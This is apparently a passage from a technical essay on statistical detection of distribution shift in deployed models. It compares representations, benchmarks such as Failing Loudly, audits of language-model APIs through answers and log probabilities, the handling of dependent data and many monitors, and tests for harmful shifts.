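Class probabilities can hide even more changes. Suppose the classifier has four classes and its 16 numbers are the activations (internal values) that feed its last layer. That layer computes one score per class, and the probabilities depend only on three independent differences between the scores. The activations can therefore move in 13 of the 16 dimensions without changing any probability.

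Monitoring activations can also miss shifts. Many networks use units that output zero for every negative input. If a shift moves one unit's input from around −1 to around −3 and affects nothing else, the activations stay the same.

Song simulated this kind of failure with 200-dimensional Gaussian data. A detector that projected the data onto one fixed direction found 443 of 500 mean shifts along that direction. When the shifts were equally large but at right angles to it, the detector found 34, close to the number expected from false positives. Another simulation rotated 3 × 3 covariance matrices, which leaves their eigenvalues unchanged. A detector that received only the eigenvalues had a power of 4.6% when each matrix came from 12 measurements and 3.2% when it came from 40. With the full matrices, the power was 72.4% for 12 measurements and 100% for 40.

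The theorem requires the whole distribution of the representation to stay the same. If two coordinates keep their own distributions but become correlated, a detector that receives both can still find the change. It can't if it tests each coordinate separately with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the false positive rate α equally among the K tests. Each test then raises an alarm with probability at most α/K, so the probability of any alarm is at most α.

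### Why discarding information can help

Discarding dimensions can raise a test's power by removing noise, but it never adds evidence, because no representation can increase the sKL of a change.

In the earlier table for mean shifts, the smallest detectable sKL with 64 reference vectors and a batch of 32 was 5.5 in 1,024 dimensions and 0.90 in 16. Reducing the dimensions from 1,024 to 16 therefore helps detection if the 16 retain more than about 16% of the sKL. A random projection retains 16/1,024, or 1.6%, on average, so it usually makes detection harder. A good representation concentrates the change in a few numbers, but the operator has to choose it without knowing what the change will be.

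An operator who can't decide between two representations can monitor both and split the false positive rate between them. For a roughly Gaussian statistic, testing each at a 2.5% false positive rate instead of 5% takes about 27% more data to keep 80% power.

### Fitting the representation

As with QuantTree after PCA, fitting a representation to the reference sample can make normal data look shifted, especially in high dimensions. Suppose the data have 1,024 independent coordinates with variance 1, and the operator computes principal components from 64 reference vectors. Along the first component, those vectors will have a variance of about 25, but new normal vectors will have a variance of 1. A test that is sensitive to variance would raise an alarm on most normal batches.

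Using separate data again solves the problem. With a permutation test, the operator can instead fit the representation to the pooled old and new vectors, without using the labels that distinguish them. Song explains that shuffling the labels then leaves the fit unchanged, so the operator computes it only once.

A deployed model's outputs are usually more confident on examples it was trained on, so an operator who monitors outputs and uses training examples as the reference would see a shift even if the new data came from the same population. The reference has to consist of examples the model hasn't learned from.

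Nie and Yue (2026) separate the data further in *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features*. Their detector summarizes the geometric shape of each recent window of data and reduces it to one score. They fit the score, set its threshold and evaluate the detector on separate stretches of data, leaving gaps between stretches taken from a continuous recording. Dividing 64 vectors this way would leave very few for each step. Fitting the score also requires examples from after the change, which most operators don't have.

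### Six possible representations

| Representation | Source of the fit | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs | None | Discard nothing | Noise from every dimension |
| Random projections | None | Can't overfit the reference | Usually retain only a small share of a change |
| Principal components | Separate unlabelled data | Follow the main patterns of variation | Miss shifts along low-variance directions |
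| Class probabilities | The deployed model | Few numbers, closely tied to its decisions | Miss changes that don't affect its answers |
| Hidden activations | The deployed model | Contain features that the probabilities omit | Often hundreds or thousands of dimensions |
| Pretrained embeddings | A separate model trained on other data | Need no local data to fit | May omit details that matter for this task |

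An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes to represent an image or a text. Embeddings from a separate model stay comparable when the operator updates the deployed model. An update changes the deployed model's activations and probabilities even if the inputs stay the same. An operator who monitors inputs through the deployed model should therefore keep a frozen copy of it for the detector, or recompute the reference after each update.

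### An early benchmark on images

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared many of these representations on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They altered the test sets by adding noise to images, by rotating, moving and enlarging them, by making small changes designed to fool a classifier, and by removing examples of one class. Most alterations affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the eligible images.

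Each representation was fitted on training images, then used to compare validation images with between 10 and 10,000 test images at a 5% significance level. Principal components, random projections and autoencoders all reduced an image to 32 numbers. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it from the compressed version. One autoencoder was left untrained, making it a kind of random nonlinear projection.

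Rabanser and colleagues mainly used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. They ran it on each dimension of the representation separately, with a Bonferroni correction. They also tried maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares all the dimensions jointly. The table shows the share of shifts detected, averaged over both datasets and all the simulated shifts.

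| Representation | Separate tests, 20 new images | Separate tests, 100 | Separate tests, 1,000 | MMD, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 15% | 36% | 54% | 28% |
| Random projections | 15% | 27% | 55% | 31% |
| Principal components | 15% | 36% | 54% | 38% |
| Untrained autoencoder | 16% | 33% | 56% | 43% |
| Trained autoencoder | 23% | 38% | 55% | 38% |
| Class probabilities | 28% | 47% | 70% | 35% |

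Testing each class probability separately detected shift best overall. With 100 images, the detection rate was 47%, compared with 22% for a chi-square test on the predicted class alone. The predicted class doesn't show when a model becomes less confident without changing its answers.

Part of the advantage of monitoring outputs comes from running fewer tests. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 pixel values but only ten class probabilities, so each pixel test must meet a stricter threshold. With 64 reference images and 32 new ones, the gap between cumulative distributions would have to exceed about 0.52 for a pixel, compared with 0.37 for a class probability.

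With the MMD, however, the untrained autoencoder beat class probabilities at every sample size. The ranking of representations therefore depends on the test, and it may not hold for a different mix of shifts.

The theoretical case for monitoring a classifier's outputs rests on label shift, where only the class frequencies change. Suppose a classifier with two classes predicts A for 90% of true As and 20% of true Bs. If p is the share of true As, it predicts A with probability 0.2 + 0.7p, so any change in p changes the distribution of its predictions. If it predicted A equally often for both classes, that distribution would not depend on p.

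Yet in the benchmark, class probabilities were poor at detecting the removal of examples from one class. They detected 7% of these shifts with 100 images, 33% with 500 and 70% with 10,000. These shifts are hard to detect because removing an entire class out of ten moves a cumulative distribution by at most about 0.1, while the detection threshold with 100 new images is at least 0.17. Removing a tenth of the class lowers its share only from 10% to 9.1%. Detecting that reliably takes about 6,700 images, even for someone who observes the true classes and knows the original share exactly.

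Detection rates for the other shifts varied just as much. With 20 images, the class-probability test detected every case in which the new data contained only images of the digit zero (or one class of photograph) and some images were also distorted. It never detected weak noise with 20 images, and detected it only 10% of the time with 10,000. The 47% average is therefore a poor estimate of the power against any particular shift.

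The benchmark's sample sizes refer to the new images, so it doesn't separate the effect of a small reference from that of a small batch. Rabanser and colleagues also ran the tests with no shift, but they plotted those results and gave no table of false positive rates to compare with the detection rates.

### Activations from aerial images

*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* tests activations taken just before the classification layer. The researchers trained three networks to classify aerial images from the RESISC45 collection, then switched to images from two other collections, AID and UCMerced. They kept only the classes the collections had in common and grouped the new images into windows of 16, 32 or 64.

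The experiments used four tests from Alibi-Detect and four from NannyML. For ResNet18 on the switch to UCMerced, Alibi-Detect's Cramér-von Mises test had a high detection rate even with 16 images. This test sums the squared gaps between cumulative distributions instead of taking the largest gap. NannyML's Hellinger test detected few shifts with small windows. The same detector could behave differently with another network or collection.

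The detection rate is the share of shifted windows that raised an alarm. The main text does not report how often unshifted windows raised one, which matters because ResNet18 has 512 activations at that layer. A detector that tested each activation at the 5% level without correction, and raised an alarm if any test was positive, would raise one on almost every unshifted window.

The change was also large, with ResNet18's accuracy falling from 98.2% on the original collection to 84.4% on UCMerced. A detector that catches this change could still miss subtler shifts.

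*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* also tested whether scores from a third package, PyTorch-OOD, could distinguish individual shifted images from normal ones. The highest class probability had an AUC of 0.724, and the Mahalanobis distance between activations was slightly better at 0.773. Both scores are too weak to judge a single image, since their false positive rates were 83% and 85% at a true positive rate of 95%.

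The same weak scores could detect shift very well when averaged over a batch. If the highest class probability is roughly Gaussian, an AUC of 0.724 corresponds to a shift of 0.84 standard deviations. Comparing the average score of 64 reference images with that of 32 new ones would detect this shift about 99% of the time at a 5% false positive rate. With only 16 new images, the power would still be about 91%. This rough calculation assumes independent images and a known direction of change, but it suggests that an operator with a small reference sample should try one output score before testing hundreds of activations.

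### Comparing language-model outputs

Companies often use a language model through an API, a service that receives prompts and returns text. The provider may compress the model to save money, retrain it or replace it without notice. A company can check for this by sending the same prompts at different times and comparing the answers. Because the prompts don't change, a shift in the answers comes from the model or the system that runs it. With ordinary traffic, the answers may also shift because users have started asking different questions.

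Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turn this check into a two-sample test. The reference answers can come from the model's published weights or from the API at an earlier date. The test compares the two sets of answers using the MMD with a kernel that counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token (a word or part of a word).

The average of this kernel depends only on how often each token appears at each position. For one prompt, the squared MMD is therefore

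MMD² = Σ_i Σ_v (p_i(v) − q_i(v))²,

where p_i(v) and q_i(v) are the probabilities of token v at position i under the old and new models. Suppose the old model answers "yes gladly" half the time and "no sorry" half the time, and the new one answers "yes sorry" or "no gladly" equally often. Every position has the same token frequencies as before, so the squared MMD is zero.

A kernel that counts only identical answers would detect this change, but long answers are hardly ever identical, so with small samples it usually finds no matches. Gao and colleagues accept missing some changes in exchange for more power to detect common ones.

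The main simulations used 25 prompts that asked a model to continue a Wikipedia passage, with up to 50 tokens per answer. Each side supplied 250 answers, an average of ten per prompt. At a 5% false positive rate, the test had a median power of 77.4% across compressed and watermarked versions of five models. (Watermarking biases the choice of tokens so that the provider can later recognize the text.) Power was much lower when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers.

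The test also detected fine-tuning (further training on new examples) more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. Gao and colleagues used characters instead of tokens to compare different models, because the models use different tokens. The test distinguished every pair outside the Llama family in all simulations, but within that family, power was about 75% for some pairs.

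The thresholds in these simulations came from repeatedly drawing new samples from the reference model. A user with only 250 stored answers can't do that and would have to shuffle the old and new answers together. Gao and colleagues report the same trends with shuffling but warn that it may reduce power.

They then tested 31 commercial endpoints, each a particular model from a particular provider, and flagged 11 as different from the published weights. They repeated each test on ten samples at the 1% significance level. They flagged an endpoint only if at least half of the repetitions rejected the null hypothesis and the endpoint differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version. These rules guard against false accusations, but they also mean that each verdict rests on more than ten answers per prompt.

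*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) later applied the test at the 5% significance level to three "shadow" APIs, which offer indirect access to well-known models. On two sets of difficult questions, the answers that one provider sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from the official models' answers. According to the paper, passing the test doesn't certify that a provider serves the right model, because the comparison covers only the sampled questions.

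A provider could also recognize test prompts and send them to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* proposes a test that avoids recognizable query patterns. It compares the API with an authentic copy of the model that the user runs locally. Users can generate as many reference answers as their compute allows, so the reference sample need not be small, but running the copy requires the model's weights.

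### Probabilities instead of text

A sampled token gives little information about the probabilities that produced it. Detecting a rise in one token's probability from 0.50 to 0.52 takes about 7,700 sampled tokens from before the change and 7,700 from after it, for 80% power at a 5% false positive rate. If the API also reports the logarithm of each probability, the same change raises the reported value by 0.039. With random variation of 0.03 between requests, about eight requests before the change and eight after it would be enough.

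In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x", request one token and record the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary slightly between identical requests because the provider processes them alongside other traffic and on different hardware. The test therefore averages each token's log probability over ten old requests and, separately, over ten new ones. It then averages the absolute differences between the old and new values across tokens, and finds a p-value by shuffling requests between the two groups.

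They tested it on 290 altered versions of five small models, including some versions that were only one fine-tuning step away from the original. For each prompt, every method compared ten outputs from the original model with ten from the altered version.

| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|
| One token's log probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
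| Model Equality Testing, 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The log-probability test could reliably detect when about one in 1,000 of a model's weights had been removed, whereas Model Equality Testing could do so only when half had been removed. All three methods struggled with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adds a small set of trainable weights. The low AUC for Model Equality Testing is consistent with its earlier 77.4% power, since many of these changes were much smaller.

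Users can't work out from an AUC how many false alarms to expect. A test run every hour at a 5% level would raise about 440 false alarms a year on an unchanged endpoint. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 live endpoints hourly for more than four months and identified likely changes, including nine at Fireworks over 4.1 endpoint-years. They count new hardware or software that alters the probabilities as a change, so an alarm doesn't necessarily mean that the provider has altered the model.

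Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) considers users who receive only text, and aims to minimize the sum of the false positive and false negative rates at low cost. That sum can be misleading for continuous monitoring, because it is the same for a test with 1% false positives and 20% misses as for one with 20% false positives and 1% misses, though the second would raise a false alarm on about one in five checks of an unchanged model.

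An operator who runs the language model can also monitor its activations. A layer of Llama 3 8B produces 4,096 of them for each token. With 64 reference vectors and a batch of 32, a test over all coordinates would reliably detect a mean shift only if its sKL were at least about 11. This figure assumes that the vectors are independent, but activations from neighbouring tokens in one text are closely related. A sample of 64 tokens from a single answer therefore contains much less information than one token from each of 64 answers.

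## Dependent data, many monitors and harmless shifts

Observations from a deployed model are often dependent. Tokens from one answer are an extreme case, but requests can be dependent too, because a user who sends one unusual request often sends several more, and the mix of users differs between day and night. Most of the detectors described so far assume that normal observations are independent, or at least exchangeable, and many raise too many false alarms when this assumption fails.

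Suppose neighbouring observations of one variable have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further step. The variance of an average over a long stretch is then larger than for independent data by a factor of

1 + 2(0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …) = 3.

A one-sided test at the 5% level raises an alarm at 1.645 standard errors. Because the true standard error is √3 times the assumed one, this threshold is only 0.95 true standard errors, and the test raises a false alarm about 17% of the time. A permutation test has the same problem, because shuffling breaks up runs of similar values and makes averages look more stable than they are.

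False alarms become more common as the test covers more coordinates. If all 16 of the classifier's inputs have this correlation over time, a test on the squared distance between the old and new means would flag about 92% of normal batches.

Cycles also cause false alarms. Song describes an analysis of 232 daily networks that recorded which of 96 people were near each other. The largest difference was in December, during finals week. Song points out that judging how surprising this difference is requires a model of normal day-to-day variation, including any weekly pattern.

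### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is thinning. Keeping every fourth observation lowers the correlation between neighbours to 0.06 and the false positive rate to about 6%, but it also shrinks the reference sample from 64 vectors to 16 and a batch from 32 to eight. For estimating a mean, the 64 dependent vectors are equivalent to about 21 independent ones and the remaining 16 to about 14, so thinning discards about a third of the information.

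Block resampling keeps all the data. The operator cuts the old and new data into blocks of consecutive observations and shuffles whole blocks, which preserves the dependence inside each one. With blocks of eight, the classifier's data form eight old blocks and four new ones, which can be arranged in 495 ways. Averages of neighbouring blocks still have a correlation of about 0.1, so the false positive rate would be slightly above its target. Blocks of 16 would reduce this correlation, but they allow only 15 arrangements. The smallest possible p-value is then 1/15, or 6.7%, so a test at the 5% level cannot raise an alarm.

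The operator could instead estimate the correlation and raise the threshold to match. With 64 values, an estimate of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.11, so correlations of 0.39 and 0.61 are both plausible, which give variance factors of 2.3 and 4.1.

To account for daily cycles, the operator can compare each batch with only the reference vectors from the same time of day. Splitting the day into four six-hour periods leaves 16 reference vectors in each. In the earlier example of a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, this lowers the best possible power from 64% to 26%. Making every batch span a whole day avoids splitting the reference sample, but a change early in the morning goes unnoticed until the day ends.

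None of these remedies can make up for what the reference sample lacks. At forty cases a day, 64 vectors cover less than two days, so they contain almost no information about how much normal days differ.

### Outliers in the stream

A few bad readings can also look like a shift. If 2% of the values are 50 standard deviations too high, the mean rises by one standard deviation even though the other 98% haven't changed.

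*Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) works out how far a detector can tolerate such values. In its model, each observation comes from an arbitrary distribution with probability at most ε. After Δ observations, the mean of the other observations changes by κ, and the detector has to find this change while ignoring the outliers.

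No method can do this reliably if κ is below either of two limits. The first is roughly 1/√Δ, because the detector has to estimate the old mean from the data before the change. The second comes from the outliers and is roughly ε√log(1/ε) for data with Gaussian-like tails, and √ε for heavy-tailed data about which the operator knows only that the variance is finite. With 1% outliers, these last two expressions are about 0.02 and 0.1 standard deviations, ignoring constants.

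With 64 normal observations, 1/√Δ is 0.125, so the shortage of data limits the monitor more than a 1% share of outliers does, even with heavy tails. Outliers become the main obstacle only after the monitor has collected much more normal data.

Above both limits, a moderate change takes on the order of log(Δ/α)/κ² observations to detect, where α is the permitted probability of a false alarm. This is the usual rate for data without outliers. But the delay stops falling for very large changes, because the detector needs several extreme values to rule out a run of outliers. These results cover changes in the mean of independent observations, so they don't apply to a fault that corrupts every reading for an hour.

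Tang and colleagues note that many nonparametric methods are less sensitive to extreme values. A histogram, for example, counts an outlier as one vector in one bin, however extreme it is. Whether a rise in the number of outliers should raise an alarm depends on the use; a broken sensor, for instance, warrants one if the model relies on that sensor.

### Many monitors

An operator running 1,000 monitors, each with an ARL0 of 10,000, should expect a false alarm about every 10 steps if every monitor receives one observation per step. For the whole collection to have an ARL0 of about 10,000, each monitor needs an ARL0 of 10 million.

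For a monitor that knows both P and Q, the delay is roughly log(ARL0)/KL(Q, P). Making false alarms 1,000 times rarer, as the correction does, therefore lengthens the delay by only 75%, from 74 observations to 129 for a Gaussian shift of half a standard deviation.

Correcting the threshold delays detection much more when the reference sample is small. With 256 reference values, the average evidence for this shift in the betting methods could reach the uncorrected threshold after about 104 changed values, but it needs at least 260 to reach the corrected one. With 64 reference values, the average evidence is limited to 8 nats, which is below both the uncorrected threshold of 9.2 nats and the corrected one of 16.1.

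Batch tests have a similar problem. To keep the chance of any false alarm across 1,000 tests at or below 5%, a Bonferroni correction runs each test at the 0.005% level. A roughly Gaussian test that had 80% power against some shift at the 5% level has only 8% power at the stricter level, and it needs 3.6 times as much data to get back to 80%. A permutation test also needs at least 19,999 shuffles to produce a p-value as low as 0.005%.

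Song notes that a Bonferroni correction over several scans of the same data is valid but can be conservative, because it ignores the dependence between the scans. Monitors that receive the same traffic are dependent in the same way. The operator can account for this by applying each shuffle to all the monitors at once and recording the largest statistic.

Another option is to control the share of alarms that are false, instead of the chance of any false alarm. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from K monitors, finds the largest i for which the ith smallest is at most 0.05·i/K, and raises an alarm for the i monitors with the smallest p-values. If 20 of 1,000 monitors have p-values below 0.001, all 20 raise an alarm, although the Bonferroni threshold is 0.00005. The procedure usually doesn't help detect a change that affects only one monitor, because that monitor's p-value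 still has to meet the Bonferroni threshold.

E-detectors make it easy to pool evidence when a fault affects many monitors. The average of their totals has the same ARL0 bound as each total, as long as every monitor's bets stay fair given what all the monitors have observed. With 1,000 monitors and a threshold of 10,000 for the average, a single affected monitor must reach 10 million to raise an alarm. If a fault affects 100 monitors equally, each needs to reach only 100,000.

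### Testing for harm directly

Even a correct alarm can waste the operator's time, because many shifts hardly affect accuracy. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, give an example with two Gaussian classes whose centres are four standard deviations apart. The share of the second class falls from 70% to 30%, which moves the average input by 1.6 standard deviations. Almost any detector would detect this shift, but the error rate of the best classifier for the old data rises only from about 2% to 3%.

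When the class centres are two standard deviations apart, a shift in class proportions can raise or lower the error rate. If the second class grows from 25% to 75% of the data, the error rate doubles from 13% to 26%. If that class instead shrinks to 10%, the error rate falls to 9%.

If correct labels arrive, even late, the operator can test the error rate itself. Podkopaev and Ramdas compute an upper confidence bound U on the old error rate and a lower confidence bound L_t on the average error rate over the first t new cases. They raise an alarm when

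L_t > U + ε,

where ε is the increase that the operator is willing to tolerate. The lower bound holds for all t at once, so the operator can check it after every label. The chance of ever raising an alarm while the true increase stays within ε is at most a chosen δ.

In a simulation, repeated checking with an ordinary confidence bound quickly pushed the false alarm rate above the 10% error allowance. Splitting the allowance across successive checks restores the guarantee but soon leaves very little for later checks. If each check gets half as much as the one before, the tenth gets 0.01%.

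In experiments by Podkopaev and Ramdas, how severe a shift looked was a poor guide to how much it harmed the model. They applied blur, zigzag lines and small displacements to handwritten digits and tested whether a network's error rate had risen by 10 percentage points. Only displacement was consistently harmful, although it arguably looks the mildest of the three to a person. On small colour photographs with three levels of fog, only the densest fog consistently made the model's prediction sets miss the correct answer too often.

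The method needs many labels from both before and after the change. With 1,000 labelled reference cases, U was about 2.5 percentage points above the observed error rate. With 64 cases, Hoeffding's inequality, the standard bound for values between 0 and 1, adds 17 points at 97.5% confidence. Sharper bounds would reduce this margin but not remove it.

Averaging from the first case also delays the alarm when a shift comes late. If the error rate is 10% for 1,000 cases and then jumps to 30%, the average takes another 333 cases to rise by 5 percentage points. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy that, like e-detectors, starts a new test at every case and has a guarantee on ARL0. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies a related method to the same problem and finds that the expected delay is shorter when the loss increases more.

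When labels are scarce, the operator can use a second model to predict the missing ones, then correct the resulting error estimate with the few true labels available (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026, *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*). Suppose the predicted labels give an error rate of 12% on the unlabelled cases. On the labelled cases, they give 10%, but the true rate is 15%. The corrected estimate is 12 + (15 − 10) = 17%. Poor predictions make this estimate noisier but don't bias it.

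Zhang and colleagues tested this with one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per step. As noise in photographs increased, the true error rate passed the tolerated level at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for labels alone, while a method with no labels never raised one. In another test, a language model began to receive questions it couldn't answer, and its error rate passed the tolerated level at step 280. Their method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for labels alone. These gains are useful but modest, and the default settings allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm.

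### Disagreement among plausible models

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method that tries to single out harmful shifts without new labels. It assumes that models which fit the training data equally well should agree on inputs similar to that data. If they start to disagree, the training data no longer determine the answer, and the deployed model may well be wrong.

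1. Train the model with a last layer that produces a probability distribution over class scores instead of one fixed set of scores.
2. Take a batch of held-out normal inputs and record the model's usual predictions. Draw many alternative sets of predictions from the distribution, and find the share of inputs on which each set disagrees with the usual predictions. Keep the largest share.
3. Repeat this for many normal batches to learn how large the maximum disagreement normally gets.
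4. Do the same with each new batch, and raise an alarm if its maximum disagreement is above the 1 − α quantile of the normal values.

Nguyen and colleagues assume that the rule linking inputs to correct labels hasn't changed. They show that whenever accuracy then falls, some model that fits the old data well must disagree with the deployed model more often on the new data than on the old. They also try to prove the converse, that more disagreement implies lower accuracy, but their proof requires the disagreement rate to rise by at least 2(κ + ε). Here κ is a limit on the total variation distance between the old and new inputs, and ε is the error allowed for models that fit the old data. The probability that two fixed models disagree, like that of any event, can change by at most κ. The condition can therefore never hold for a real shift, so the claim that D3M ignores harmless shifts depends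 on experiments.

The paper also identifies harmful shifts that D3M can't detect. If the plausible models already disagree a lot on normal data, their maximum disagreement may not rise when the data shifts. D3M's power is then about as low as its false positive rate, whatever the sample size. A more accurate deployed model makes this less likely.

In the main experiments, Nguyen and colleagues used three changes known to reduce accuracy: heart patients from other hospitals, a newly collected set of photographs (CIFAR-10.1), and tissue slides from other hospitals. They set the false positive rate at 10%. The table compares D3M with an MMD test that learns its kernel, a classifier two-sample test, and Detectron, an earlier disagreement method that retrains models during deployment.

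| Method | Heart patients, 10 / 50 cases | Photographs, 10 / 50 | Tissue slides, 10 / 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 38% / 69% | 40% / 74% | 89% / 99% |
| Detectron | 24% / 82% | 37% / 83% | 97% / 96% |
| MMD with a learned kernel | 9% / 27% | 24% / 5% | 42% / 69% |
| Classifier two-sample test | 15% / 98% | 3% / 4% | 11% / 59% |

On the photographs, the two plain shift tests were nearly useless with 50 cases, while both disagreement methods usually raised an alarm. D3M's main advantage over Detectron is that it needs no training data after deployment. But D3M's results varied a lot between runs. With 20 heart patients, its average detection rate was 25%, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points.

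The evidence on harmless shifts comes from hospital records. A model trained on data from before 2018 lost little accuracy in later half-year periods, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. When a model trained on adults aged 18 to 52 was applied to more patients of other ages, its accuracy fell and D3M raised alarms.

These small samples are batches of new cases. The normal disagreement rates came from repeated draws from a large held-out set. An operator with only 64 reference vectors would have to draw every batch of 50 from those same 64, and this would understate how much normal batches vary.

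### Reproducing the shift on labelled data

D3M raises an alarm but doesn't estimate how much the shift hurts the model's performance. Leest and colleagues estimate this by recreating the shift in older, labeled data.

Their running example is a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening may fall because people are listening less, in which case more of them will leave. It may also fall because a failed database join filled in zeros for active listeners, which doesn't change the true departure rate.

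For a pipeline fault, the method reproduces the fault in the labelled data, for example by removing the same share of ages and filling the gaps as the live pipeline does. For a population change, it gives more weight to the kinds of labelled cases that have become more common, using only variables that the fault didn't affect. It then runs the model on the altered data and scores the predictions against the known labels.

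Suppose half of the labelled users are active, with a 10% error rate, and half are inactive, with a 30% error rate. If inactive users now make up 80% of all users, the estimated error rate rises from 20% to 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 30% = 26%. With 64 labelled users, this estimate would have a standard error of 6 to 7 percentage points.

Assuming the wrong cause of a shift can give worse estimates than ignoring the shift. Reweighting assumes that the population has changed. Optimal transport carries old labels over to similar new cases, which in effect assumes a pipeline fault. The table gives the average error in estimates of the F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1.

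| Simulated cause | Assuming no effect | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less active users | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Treating both causes together usually reduced the error. Across twelve datasets with simulated missing values, the average error in the F1 score was 0.026, compared with 0.040 with reweighting alone and 0.048 when assuming no effect. On loan defaults with missing values, however, assuming no effect was slightly more accurate.

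The method can also estimate the benefit of a repair by undoing one fault and scoring the model again. In a twelve-week simulation of the music service, one failed join affected many users but was hardly worth repairing, while a wrong payment code mattered much more.

In the same simulation, the method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the departure rate nearly doubled. The faults in these tests were artificial. Leest and colleagues mostly assumed that the operator had identified them correctly, though finding the fault may be the hardest part in practice.

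### The case for plain shift detection

A plain shift detector needs no labels, second model or list of possible faults, and the operator doesn't have to decide in advance which changes matter. In the music example, a test on labelled errors would have started 37 days late because labels took that long to arrive. An unexpected alarm may be worth investigating even when accuracy hasn't fallen, because a broken data feed that does no harm today may do harm after the next update.

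It can't detect concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged, as when a lender receives the same kinds of applications as before but a recession makes more borrowers default. D3M and the method of Leest and colleagues can't either, because both assume that the old relation between inputs and outcomes still holds.

Labelled cases can reveal a rise in a model's error rate, but a small reference sample limits this test too. Suppose the error rate rises from 10% to 20%, and the operator has 64 labelled reference cases. Even with unlimited new labelled cases, a test with a 5% false positive rate would detect the rise only about 70% of the time.
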